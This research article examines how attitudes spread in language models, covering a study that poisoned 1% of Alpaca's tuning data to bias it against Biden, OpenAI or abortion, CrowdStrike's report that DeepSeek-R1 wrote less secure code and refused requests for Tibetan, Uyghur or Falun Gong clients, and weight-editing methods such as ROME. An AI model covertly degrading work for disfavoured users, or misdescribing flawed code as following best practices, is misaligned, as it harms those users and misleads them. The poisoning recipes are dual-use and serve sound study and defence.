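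The hidden instruction for one model was to make the sentiment toward Joe Biden subtly more negative where appropriate. Instructions for other models targeted OpenAI and abortion. The researchers used Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and replaced 520 of these (1%) with slanted answers to questions about the target. They asked each model 200 new open-ended questions about its topic. ChatGPT classified the sentiment of the answers, and GPT-4 rated their quality from 1 to 10.

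The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, and from 10% to 32% for abortion. When the added answers to the same kind of Biden questions were unslanted, the rate was 0.5%, so the slant caused the change, not the extra material about Biden.

On general questions the Biden model scored 5.0, about the same as the 5.1 it scored before. On questions about Biden its quality score fell from 7.3 to 5.3. When Yan and colleagues explicitly gave the hidden instruction to the larger model that had written the slanted answers, its score fell by almost the same amount, from 7.8 to 5.7. The lower scores therefore probably reflect GPT-4 penalising the bias, rather than damage from training to the model's ability to discuss Biden. Human readers might not notice the bias, which the researchers found hard to spot without looking things up.

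A small amount of slanted data was enough. With 26 slanted examples, 0.05% of the training set, 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 examples, 40% were. Increasing the slanted data beyond 1% of the training set made no further difference, probably because some test questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, leave little room for criticism. Larger models were no less susceptible. In a series of models trained with LoRA, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion.

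Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because the pretraining data contained little about it, while people have argued about abortion at length for decades. This explanation is plausible and fits Lehr and colleagues' results for well-known chief executives, but it is only a guess because it rests on three topics.

One of the comparison models provides evidence about spread in the opposite direction, from unrelated questions to the named topic. Its altered examples were answers to randomly chosen questions, written under the same instruction to be negative about the topic where appropriate. Most of those questions presumably had nothing to do with OpenAI, yet the rate of negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 34.5%. For Biden, the rate reached 10.5%. Some of the altered answers may have mentioned the topic unprompted, which would partly explain these results.

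The attitude was also hard to remove with a prompt. Adding an instruction to be accurate and avoid bias had almost no effect on Alpaca. On GPT-3.5, it cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the 0.5% rate for an unaltered model.

### Where the negativity stopped

To see whether the attitude spread to other names, Yan and colleagues chose nine contrast topics for each target and generated about 200 questions on each topic. These questions differed from those about the target only in topic. The table shows changes in the share of negative answers, in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' figures for all nine topics.

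| Target | Change on target | Most similar contrast topic | Average change, nine topics | Average spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | +44.5 | Kamala Harris, +1.5 | +0.3 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI | +66.0 | DeepMind, +5.3 | +1.4 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | +22.0 | Euthanasia, +2.9 | +0.4 | 0.02 |

The sentiment barely spread to other topics. The 1.5-point change for Harris, Biden's own vice president, amounts to three answers in 200. Donald Trump went from 35.5% to 36.0% and Elon Musk from 1.0% to 0.5%. For all three targets the most similar topic rose the most, which suggests that sentiment spreads slightly more to similar topics. But even DeepMind's 5.3-point rise is slightly less than two standard errors (treating the answers as independent), and with 27 contrast topics, one or two results of that size could arise by chance.

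The other 99% of the training data probably did much to keep the sentiment from spreading. It consisted of ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so a model that had become negative about politicians or technology companies in general would have fitted it badly. A developer who fine-tunes only on praise for Tarnbrook coffee has no such data to limit the spread. Yan and colleagues also point out that an attacker could protect a related topic by adding neutral examples about it. A later section discusses contrast examples of this kind.

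The result also covers only one way an attitude can spread. The contrast topics are other entities, so they test the third of the four distances. The experiment could hardly have tested the second, unrelated attributes of the same entity, because the model was trained to be negative about everything to do with Biden. The slanted examples were deliberately varied and could concern his health care plan or anything else about him, and the test questions came from the same procedure.

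Testing that distance would require narrower training. One could train a model to criticise only Biden's health care plan, then ask it whether he is punctual or a good public speaker. If its answers turned negative, the model would have generalised from the plan to Biden himself. Yan and colleagues' figures are compatible with the answers turning negative or staying the same.

Spread to entirely unrelated topics is also largely unmeasured. The researchers rated answers to 218 general questions for quality, but didn't check them for stray remarks about Biden. A model that insulted him in one of every fifty answers could still have scored about 5.

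### DeepSeek-R1 and the industrial plant in Tibet

In Yan's experiment, the attitude changed what a model wrote about a name. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a name in the system prompt seemed to affect how well a model wrote code unrelated to the name.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights in January 2025. There is good reason to think the model has attitudes on Chinese politics. China's rules for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values", and *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern consistent with that requirement in the model's answers. The audit compared DeepSeek-R1 with a set of mostly Western models on 100 China-related questions in ten categories. DeepSeek-R1 departed from the others in all ten categories, but not on 100 questions about sensitive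 subjects in American politics.

The audit also tested a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services, which did not differ from the other models on the China questions. Results for DeepSeek-R1 can therefore depend on who is running it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) partly avoids this problem because the company ran the full open-weight model directly, without DeepSeek's app or API.

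CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security-related categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added a client ("for a financial institution"), a political or geographical phrase ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs"), both, or neither. They tested 121 configurations on all 50 tasks and repeated each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

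DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the figures give 43%. It reports that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

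In one of the report's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote secret values directly into the program and produced invalid PHP, but wrote that it was following "PayPal's best practices". When the request didn't mention the Tibetan client, its code was secure. In a separate test, it built a complete web application for a Uyghur community and left the administrators' page open to anyone. The application had severe flaws every time the test was repeated. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were less severe.

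### What 27.2% is compared with

The 19% baseline is for a prompt that mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covers an earlier release of CrowdStrike's findings, reports that 22.8% of the code was flawed when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system but no place. Adding Tibet raises that by 4.4 points, a relative increase of 19%. Roughly half of the total increase from 19% to 27.2% therefore came with the words "industrial control system", which are not politically sensitive in China.

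The samples are also small. Fifty tasks repeated five times make 250 answers per configuration. A rate of 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 57 for an industrial control system anywhere and about 48 for the plain prompt. If all the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one between 48 and 68 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as that between 57 and 68 about a quarter of the time. Five attempts at the same task are not independent, so a proper analysis would compare the results task by task, which could strengthen or weaken the evidence for a difference.

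Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also suspects that CrowdStrike picked especially bad results. Uren notes that CrowdStrike published a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings, and assumes that those rates were lower. Some bad results would be expected by chance. With 120 configurations compared against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the added phrases had no effect, and about three of those would show worse code.

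CrowdStrike may well have stronger evidence than the figure it publicised. Its list of phrases implies that it combined Tibet with about a dozen kinds of client, which would give around 3,000 answers mentioning Tibet, enough to reliably detect a rise of two or three percentage points. The statement about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet may be based on such pooled data, but the report includes neither the pooled rates nor the statistical test.

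CrowdStrike also omits the most useful comparison, which is how often Western companies' models write vulnerable code when the prompt mentions Tibet. It gives rates for two of these models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, but only for prompts without any added phrase. (One was at 16%, according to Uren.) If a Western model also writes worse code for a plant in Tibet, the explanation has little to do with the Chinese Communist Party.

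CrowdStrike sells security products, including some that protect AI systems, so it stands to gain from reporting a hidden danger in a popular Chinese model. That is a reason to want the data, but it doesn't justify dismissing the result. To its credit, the company published its full list of phrases and wrote that it lacked the information to say why the code varied.

### Explanations for worse code

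CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It conjectures that training the model to favour the Chinese Communist Party's positions taught it to associate words like "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. On this account, the model behaves negatively in general when these words appear in the system prompt, and so writes worse code when given a coding task. The company sees this as a possible case of emergent misalignment. If the conjecture is right, the model's opinions about a group also spread to the quality of the work it does for that group.

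Refusal training could produce the same result without any such association. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases, its written reasoning described the group as sensitive but went on to a detailed plan for the technical request, and then its reply was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had added no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. A model trained to decline such requests might write worse code for the ones it accepts because they partly trigger the same refusal behavior.

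That account predicts that the code will be worst for the groups the model refuses most often. This holds for the Islamic State. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, quoting the Washington Post, reports a refusal rate of 61%, and flaws in 42.1% of the code for industrial control systems that the Islamic State would run. But a model's training text also contains little that is good about the Islamic State, so the negative-association account predicts the same result. Tibet would separate the two explanations better, because DeepSeek-R1 did not flatly refuse requests for Tibet, but the rise in flaws for Tibet is the one that could easily be chance.

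The model's written reasoning could also help identify the cause. If the vulnerable code came mostly from runs in which the model debated whether to help, refusal training would be the more likely cause. A learned association would be more likely if the code came just as often from runs in which the model never commented on the client.

A simpler possibility is that odd prompts produce worse code. Few programmers ask for software for a Tibetan industrial plant, and even small changes in phrasing can affect security. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical constituent at a time from security-related coding prompts and found that this affected the security of code from open models. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the security of generated code, warns that security-themed text can alter the output even when it doesn't apply to the task. This could be why the words "industrial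 control system" alone came with a higher rate.

The phrases CrowdStrike tested can't rule this out, because every place or group on its list except the United States and the Islamic State is especially sensitive for Beijing. A plant in an obscure but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan or Paraguay, would have been a useful control. If the rate for Bhutan were also 27%, Tibet's politics would be irrelevant.

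Irrelevant details in a prompt don't always matter, though. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) added demographic information about the user to coding prompts for two non-Chinese models and found no systematic pattern in the security of the code. The number of security issues still varied widely without such a pattern. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, a standard scanner flagged between 34 and 71 issues, depending on the user description, compared with 48 when there was no description. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, a slightly larger relative gap than CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

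The Washington Post's report, as Slashdot quotes it, also raises the possibility that uneven training data is the cause. Code from projects in Tibet may be of lower quality or come from less experienced programmers, and a model that imitates it would reproduce its flaws. This would fit another of CrowdStrike's findings, that the most secure code was for American clients. However, CrowdStrike saw largely the same bias, often more extreme, in a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This counts against the explanation, because Llama's own pretraining would not have had DeepSeek's particular gaps. Llama could have picked up the bias from DeepSeek-R1's answers, but it might also have been just as sensitive to odd prompts from the start.

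### Attempts to repeat the result

In the most direct attempt, two prominent triggers from CrowdStrike's report made no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz, writing on the forum LessWrong about work with Aditya Singh, ran each trigger and a control phrase on 282 coding tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests that Meta and CrowdStrike built together. It detects flaws using fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement.

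This lowers confidence in the finding but does not refute it. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison with 282 answers on each side would detect the difference only about two times in three. If the true increase from Tibet is just 4.4 points, the chance of detecting it is below one in four. Fixed rules also miss some types of flaw. They can catch a weak hashing function but may not detect that an application never checks who is logged in.

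Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) is the nearest thing to a replication on later models. In May 2026 the consulting firm tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It used nearly the same system prompt as CrowdStrike, and its 27 configurations included a financial institution based in Tibet. It also added neutral clients that CrowdStrike's list lacked, such as a local restaurant and a hobby photographer.

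The refusals have persisted. Booz Allen reproduces DeepSeek V4-Pro's reasoning about a request from a Falun Gong organisation. The reasoning mentions that the group is banned in China and ends with a decision to decline. The evidence on code quality is thinner, because the firm published changes in vulnerability only for a user who appears to work for the US government, and not separately for Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. For that user, DeepSeek V4-Pro's vulnerability score rose by about 5% and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, while Kimi K2.5's did not change and Claude's fell by 18%.

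A 5% rise with no margin of error is weak confirmation. The US government is also a different kind of client from a banned religious group, and models may have learned to associate it with particular security standards. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. According to the technical appendix, every Chinese model always refused the China-related version of a set of government tasks, but the average refusal rates in the appendix's chart range from 2% to 80%.

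One of the firm's examples does support the refusal explanation. When asked to write air-defence software, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cited in its reasoning a rule against helping with military systems, then wrote the code anyway. The code tried to load six packages that do not exist, and a scanner found more problems in it than in the code from any of that model's other provocative tests. This is a single run, but it is consistent with a partly suppressed refusal.

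Booz Allen, a major US government contractor, has interests of its own. In its report, the firm recommends barring Chinese models from government work and promotes its ability to test them. It concedes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

Both companies' tests vary the prompt and observe the code without changing the suspected cause, so they can't distinguish the effect of a political attitude from other effects of political words. Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine and alter its internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal activity of different models, identified a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that it labels as alignment with the Chinese government. It set out to measure their effect with 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and Falun Gong.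 Suppressing the DeepSeek-R1 feature and repeating CrowdStrike's coding tasks would test the conjecture much better than trying more prompts.

Something similar exists for Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports an experiment in which the company Hirundo had the model build the same web service for storing users' secrets repeatedly, changing only the client. Hirundo then attacked each running application, so the results don't rely on a language model's opinion of the code. Applications for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When the client was a democracy group in Hong Kong, a flaw that exposed each user's secrets to all the others was 28% more common.

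Hirundo next altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the test. The gaps disappeared, while on ten other coding tasks the altered model built working applications as often as the original. This is the best evidence so far that a political attitude can affect the quality of a model's code. Luria calls it proof that the weakness is in the weights, but that overstates the evidence. The test used 190 applications per client, all for one task, so a 19% relative difference is close to what chance could produce unless well over half of the applications were hackable. Retraining of any kind might also remove so small a gap, so the test needs a second altered copy from which Hirundo removes something unrelated to politics. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the alteration. Qwen3-Coder comes from Alibaba, so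 the result makes CrowdStrike's conjecture about DeepSeek-R1 more plausible but doesn't test it.

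## Editing one fact or opinion about an entity

Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove a whole political outlook. Knowledge editing is much narrower and makes a targeted change to the weights to alter one stored fact. Researchers developed it to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining the model. The best-known method follows an explicit formula, so researchers can work out on paper which other prompts an edit will affect. Nobody outside xAI can do this for Grok. Although attitudes differ from facts, a model has to connect both to a name when it learns them.

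### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called rank-one model editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began by finding where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They then scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and restored the original internal activity at one place at a time. Restoring it just before the answer made the right answer more likely again, as expected. Restoring it in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped a great deal. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately.

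Meng and colleagues treat this part of a layer as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the name the model has just read. The layer multiplies the key by a grid of weights, W. The result is the value, v, another list of numbers, which carries what the model recalls about the name:

Wk = v

Suppose a model places the coffee brand Tarnbrook in Leeds, and an editor wants it to answer Lisbon. ROME takes three steps:

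1. Find Tarnbrook's key, k\*. The editor runs the name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the activity inside the layer.
2. Find a new value, v\*. An optimiser adjusts the layer's output until the model completes "Tarnbrook is based in" with "Lisbon". A penalty keeps the continuation of "Tarnbrook is a" close to what it was, so that the company does not turn into a city.
3. Change W so that k\* now produces v\*.

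Many grids of weights would satisfy the third step. ROME uses the one that causes the least total squared error on the keys already in the store:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The bracket v\* − Wk\* is the change the editor wants in the output for Tarnbrook. C records how large the features of a key typically are, and how they vary together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, makes the edit rely less on features that are strong in most keys. The edit is called "rank-one" because the grid of numbers it adds is the product of a single column and a single row.

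### Why other prompts change

To see what the edit does to some other prompt, multiply the new weights by that prompt's key, k:

new output = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × overlap

overlap = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Wk is the old output, so the change is Tarnbrook's own change multiplied by one number. That number is 1 for Tarnbrook's key and 0 for a key with nothing in common with it. The output for the other prompt can change by a large or small amount, but always along the same line, toward the new answer about Tarnbrook or, if the overlap is negative, away from it.

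In an invented example, each key has two features, the first strong for companies and the second for anything to do with coffee. Tarnbrook's key is (2, 1), a bank's is (2, 0), and a coffee-growing valley's is (0, 1). Leaving C out for now, we calculate a key's overlap with Tarnbrook's by multiplying matching features, adding the products, and dividing by the same sum for Tarnbrook's key with itself, which is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. The bank's overlap is (2×2 + 1×0) ÷ 5 = 0.8.

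Suppose the layer's output also has two numbers, evidence for Leeds and evidence for Lisbon. Tarnbrook starts at (3, 0) and the edit moves it to (0, 3), a change of (−3, +3). The bank starts at (2, 0). Adding 0.8 of the change gives (−0.4, 2.4), so the evidence for the bank now favors Lisbon too.

C prevents this. If the company feature is typically four times as large as the coffee feature, C divides its contribution by 16. The overlaps become:

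| Name | Key | Overlap without C | Overlap with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Coffee-growing valley | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The bank now ends at (1.4, 0.6) and stays in Leeds. But the edit has to use some feature of Tarnbrook's key, and it now uses mostly coffee, so it shifts the valley instead. C reduces the disturbance to typical keys but can increase it for the few that share the name's distinctive features.

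The formula has another consequence that matters more for attitudes. This kind of model processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Tarnbrook" cannot depend on the words that follow. "Tarnbrook is based in" and "Tarnbrook treats its warehouse staff" therefore produce the same key, with an overlap of 1, and the edit changes the layer's output by the full amount for both. Only the later layers can confine the edit to the question about location. Because those layers are not linear, the change in this layer's output is proportional to the overlap, but the change in the answer the user sees is only loosely so.

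Editing a fact about one name with ROME had little effect on facts about other names. Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and then asked about similar subjects. The model preferred the correct answer for 78.1% of these subjects before editing, 75.4% after a ROME edit, and 40.4% after fine-tuning one layer on the new fact. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two rival editing methods also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, but ROME did not.

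### Implications that do not follow

A correct edit should change some other answers. For example, a model edited to say that Tarnbrook is in Lisbon should also say that Tarnbrook's head office is in Portugal. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, with six criteria, and illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table gives ROME's accuracy on GPT-2, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of facts.

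| Criterion | Example question | Correct result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 26.5% |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 37.9% |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | 37.7% |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | at least 86.8% |
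| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before | – |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues kept only successful edits, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand, so failed edits and gaps in knowledge cannot explain the low scores. Across models, the editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%.

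The last row is the most relevant to attitudes. After an edit to one fact about a person, the model got wrong more than 60% of the unrelated facts it had known about that person. The edit spread to unrelated attributes of the same entity, as the shared key would lead one to expect, but it damaged the model's knowledge of them. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 and found that the model had kept its old answer in only 27%. It avoided answering in 31% and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in 42%.

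The same models did better when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question, without changing any weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on LLaMA. LLaMA could evidently work out many of the implications of a fact in its prompt. Drawing a conclusion from information that is only in the weights, known as out-of-context reasoning, was much harder.

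Facts about well-known subjects were even harder to edit on one measure. ROME's logical generalization score on the model GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular entities have more related facts to update. If the same holds for other kinds of training, a model taught a new fact about someone as famous as Musk would be especially unlikely to update the related facts.

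Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChainEdit* that its questions rely on an outside database. If a model has learned that a university is in a different city from the one in the database, it will fail a question about where the university's graduates studied, however well it reasons. They also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, to edit single facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. LoRA scored 23.7% on logical generalization and 45.6% on relation specificity, so ROME is not the only method with this weakness.

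### Which facts move

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, note that direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, while ripple effects struggle to exceed 50%. They looked for a measure that separates the facts that move from those that do not, and settled on the similarity of gradients. An answer's gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the answer's probability. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, their measure is

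GradSim(x, y) = cosine of the angle between the gradient for x and the gradient for y

A value of 1 means that the same small change in the weights makes both answers more likely. A value near 0 means that a change which helps one does almost nothing for the other. The reasoning is the same as for overlapping keys. For a single layer and a single token, an answer's gradient is the product of its key and the direction in which the layer's output would have to move, so the measure splits into two factors:

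GradSim(x, y) = similarity of the keys × similarity of the output directions

Two questions about Tarnbrook can share a key but have dissimilar gradients if their answers need different outputs, so measuring key overlap alone would not reveal the difference.

Qin and colleagues tested the measure on RippleEdits questions with GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, using ROME and MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once. The correlation between gradient similarity and how well an edit carried over to implied facts reached 0.85. But the points fall into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the measure predicts little within each one. They also found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, so the measure is better at predicting which implied facts will update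 than which other facts the edit will wrongly change.

Qin and colleagues describe an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When asked which language he speaks, the edited model answers "Syria". They call this an over-ripple error, in which the model gives the edited answer to a different question about the same subject. Gradient similarity helps explain the error, because the edit's gradient is much closer to the gradient for answering "Syria" to the language question than to the gradient for answering "Arabic". The model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements are very similar, so training makes both more likely. When the researchers edited a fact in English and asked about it in Chinese, or the reverse, the similarity was close to zero and the new fact mostly failed to carry over.

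Gradient similarity can therefore predict that an answer will change, but not whether it should. The section on predicting and limiting the spread considers whether such measures also work for ordinary fine-tuning.

More recent work supports the role of the keys. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, grouped edits to GPT-J by how close the edited key was to the keys of other facts. The closer the keys were, the more the edits damaged facts that should have stayed the same, as the overlap formula predicts. For facts that should have changed, success was highest at moderate closeness, and very close keys could lower it when the facts needed different answers. This resembles the "Syria" error, where two questions share a subject but need different answers.

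Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, similarly found that edits mostly affect facts whose internal representations resemble those of the edited fact, even if the facts are factually unrelated. A common-sense list of related topics could omit these.

### Protecting the other facts

A newer method, AlphaEdit (2025), removes from an edit everything that would touch a chosen set of protected keys. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain how it works. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix, P, which turns every protected key into zero. The outputs for those keys then stay exactly as they were:

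(W + change × P)k = Wk for every protected key k

The directions that remain are called the null space of the protected keys. In the two-feature example, protecting the bank's key (2, 0) leaves only the coffee feature available for the edit. The bank's overlap falls to 0, but the valley's rises to 1, so the valley now receives the whole edit. Protecting the valley as well would make it impossible to edit Tarnbrook. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more directions available, but the method still protects only keys that resemble those on the list.

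Park and colleagues found that after AlphaEdit made 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer for 97.3% of the edited facts but its original correct answer for only 31.0% of neighbouring facts. Much of the damage came through features that many entities share, such as being a proper noun. On prompts about neighbours, these features accounted for 81% of AlphaEdit's effect on the first edited layer.

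Park and colleagues' own method, SUIT, removes the features that entities share from the key before computing the edit. To find these features, they collect the keys of 10,000 entities and identify the directions in which all of them are large. SUIT also limits the change in the value to two directions, which mostly make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. It made 99.7% of the edits and preserved 74.2% of the neighbouring facts. Only 2% of its effect on neighbours came through the shared features.

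Neither method is designed to update the facts that an edit implies. Dong and colleagues derive those facts with logical rules and edit them as well. On Llama 3, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but its success on the original facts fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, is designed to carry an edit through to its implications while protecting facts that should stay the same. Before changing any weights, it plans outputs for the edited fact and its implications together. It limits the changes most likely to affect the protected facts, and rejects an edit if the planned outputs no longer produce the right answers. It rejected about 4% of the requests, which count as failures in the scores below. The scores come from 839 edits to popular entities in Llama 3. The "Reasoning" score combines the two compositionality criteria.

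| Method | Edit succeeds | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Aliases | Other relations kept | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 58.2% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| SUIT | 98.7% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 68.5% | 58.2% | 47.6% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

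Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit along with the main one, so these scores are not comparable with the ones from 2023 and make the older methods look better than they are. The best method of June 2026 still loses more than a quarter of the unrelated facts about an edited subject.

Wang and colleagues take a simpler approach. After an edit, they find the facts it disturbed most and retrain the model on them, which reduced the unwanted effect by about 55% compared with the best existing method.

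### Editing an opinion

*Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies editing methods to opinions. Its benchmark covers 2,000 topics, such as the band Coldplay and the French town of Arras. For each topic, GPT-4 wrote opinions that each express one of three personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. For example, a neurotic opinion of Arras is that it may be beautiful, but beautiful places do not always bring happiness. The task is to give a model such an opinion on one topic without changing its opinions on any other topic.

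The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A classifier judged whether each new opinion expressed the intended trait. The drawdown score uses the likelihood of prewritten opinions to measure how much the edit disturbed other topics, so lower is better.

| Method | How it works | Intended trait | Drawdown on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | A helper network computes a change to the weights | 29.8% | 0.79 |
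| SERAC | A small added model handles the edited topic | No fluent text | 0.22 |
| Instruction | The prompt describes the behaviour | 68.5% | 23.83 |
| IKE | The method relies on learning from the prompt | 72.0% | 14.11 |

These results give no example of an opinion that was both successfully edited into the weights and confined to its topic. MEND, which alters the weights, disturbed other topics much less than the two prompting methods did, but only the prompting methods changed the opinion. MEND's 29.8%, which already excludes incoherent answers, is no better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three traits, and the edit often left the model unable to write fluently. Because the edit failed, its small effect on other topics doesn't show that a successful one would stay confined.

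Mao and colleagues themselves doubt the likelihood-based scores, because models edited with methods that scored well wrote poor opinions. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) later used the same benchmark and tried to produce one trait while the prompt asked for another. Every method's success varied substantially across the six possible conversions, so the difficulty also depends on the traits involved.

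### One biased sentence

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, had more success with attitudes toward groups. They edited models to hold a single stereotype, for example that the poor performer in maths is female. The test prompt describes a girl and a boy who are new to a maths class and asks for the gender of the poor performer. The prompt gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown". Editing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with ROME raised the share of stereotyped answers to such questions from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race.

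They then asked the edited models other questions of the same ambiguous form, about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. One biased sentence about gender, inserted with ROME, increased biased answers about gender in general and about race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning a single layer had similar effects, while putting the sentence in the prompt had much less effect. General ability barely changed after the ROME edits. For example, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions went from 62.4% to 62.0%.

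Editing a model to disparage girls' ability at maths also raised its measured bias about race. The prejudice may have spread to other entities, or the model may have become more likely to pick a definite answer. The edit replaces the answer "unknown" with a definite one, and the test counts any definite answer as biased, so that change alone would raise the model's bias score on every subject. Terry's experiment with sports teams had the same confound.

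A control edit would help show whether the stereotype itself spread or the model just became less willing to answer "unknown". Chen and colleagues could insert a definite but harmless answer to an ambiguous question, such as which of two people owns the red umbrella. If bias about race rose just as much, the stereotype would not explain the rise. They could also check whether the new answers about race follow common stereotypes or pick either person at random. The stable scores on general ability do not distinguish between the two explanations, because ordinary reading and maths questions rarely call for the answer "unknown".

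### How far an attitude resembles a fact

An attitude toward Tarnbrook, like a fact about it, has to become active when the model reads the name. If training changes what the middle layers produce at that point, then by the overlap argument the change affects answers to every question about Tarnbrook and, more weakly, answers about names with similar keys. Yan and colleagues found a large effect on OpenAI and at most a slight one on DeepMind, which is consistent with this.

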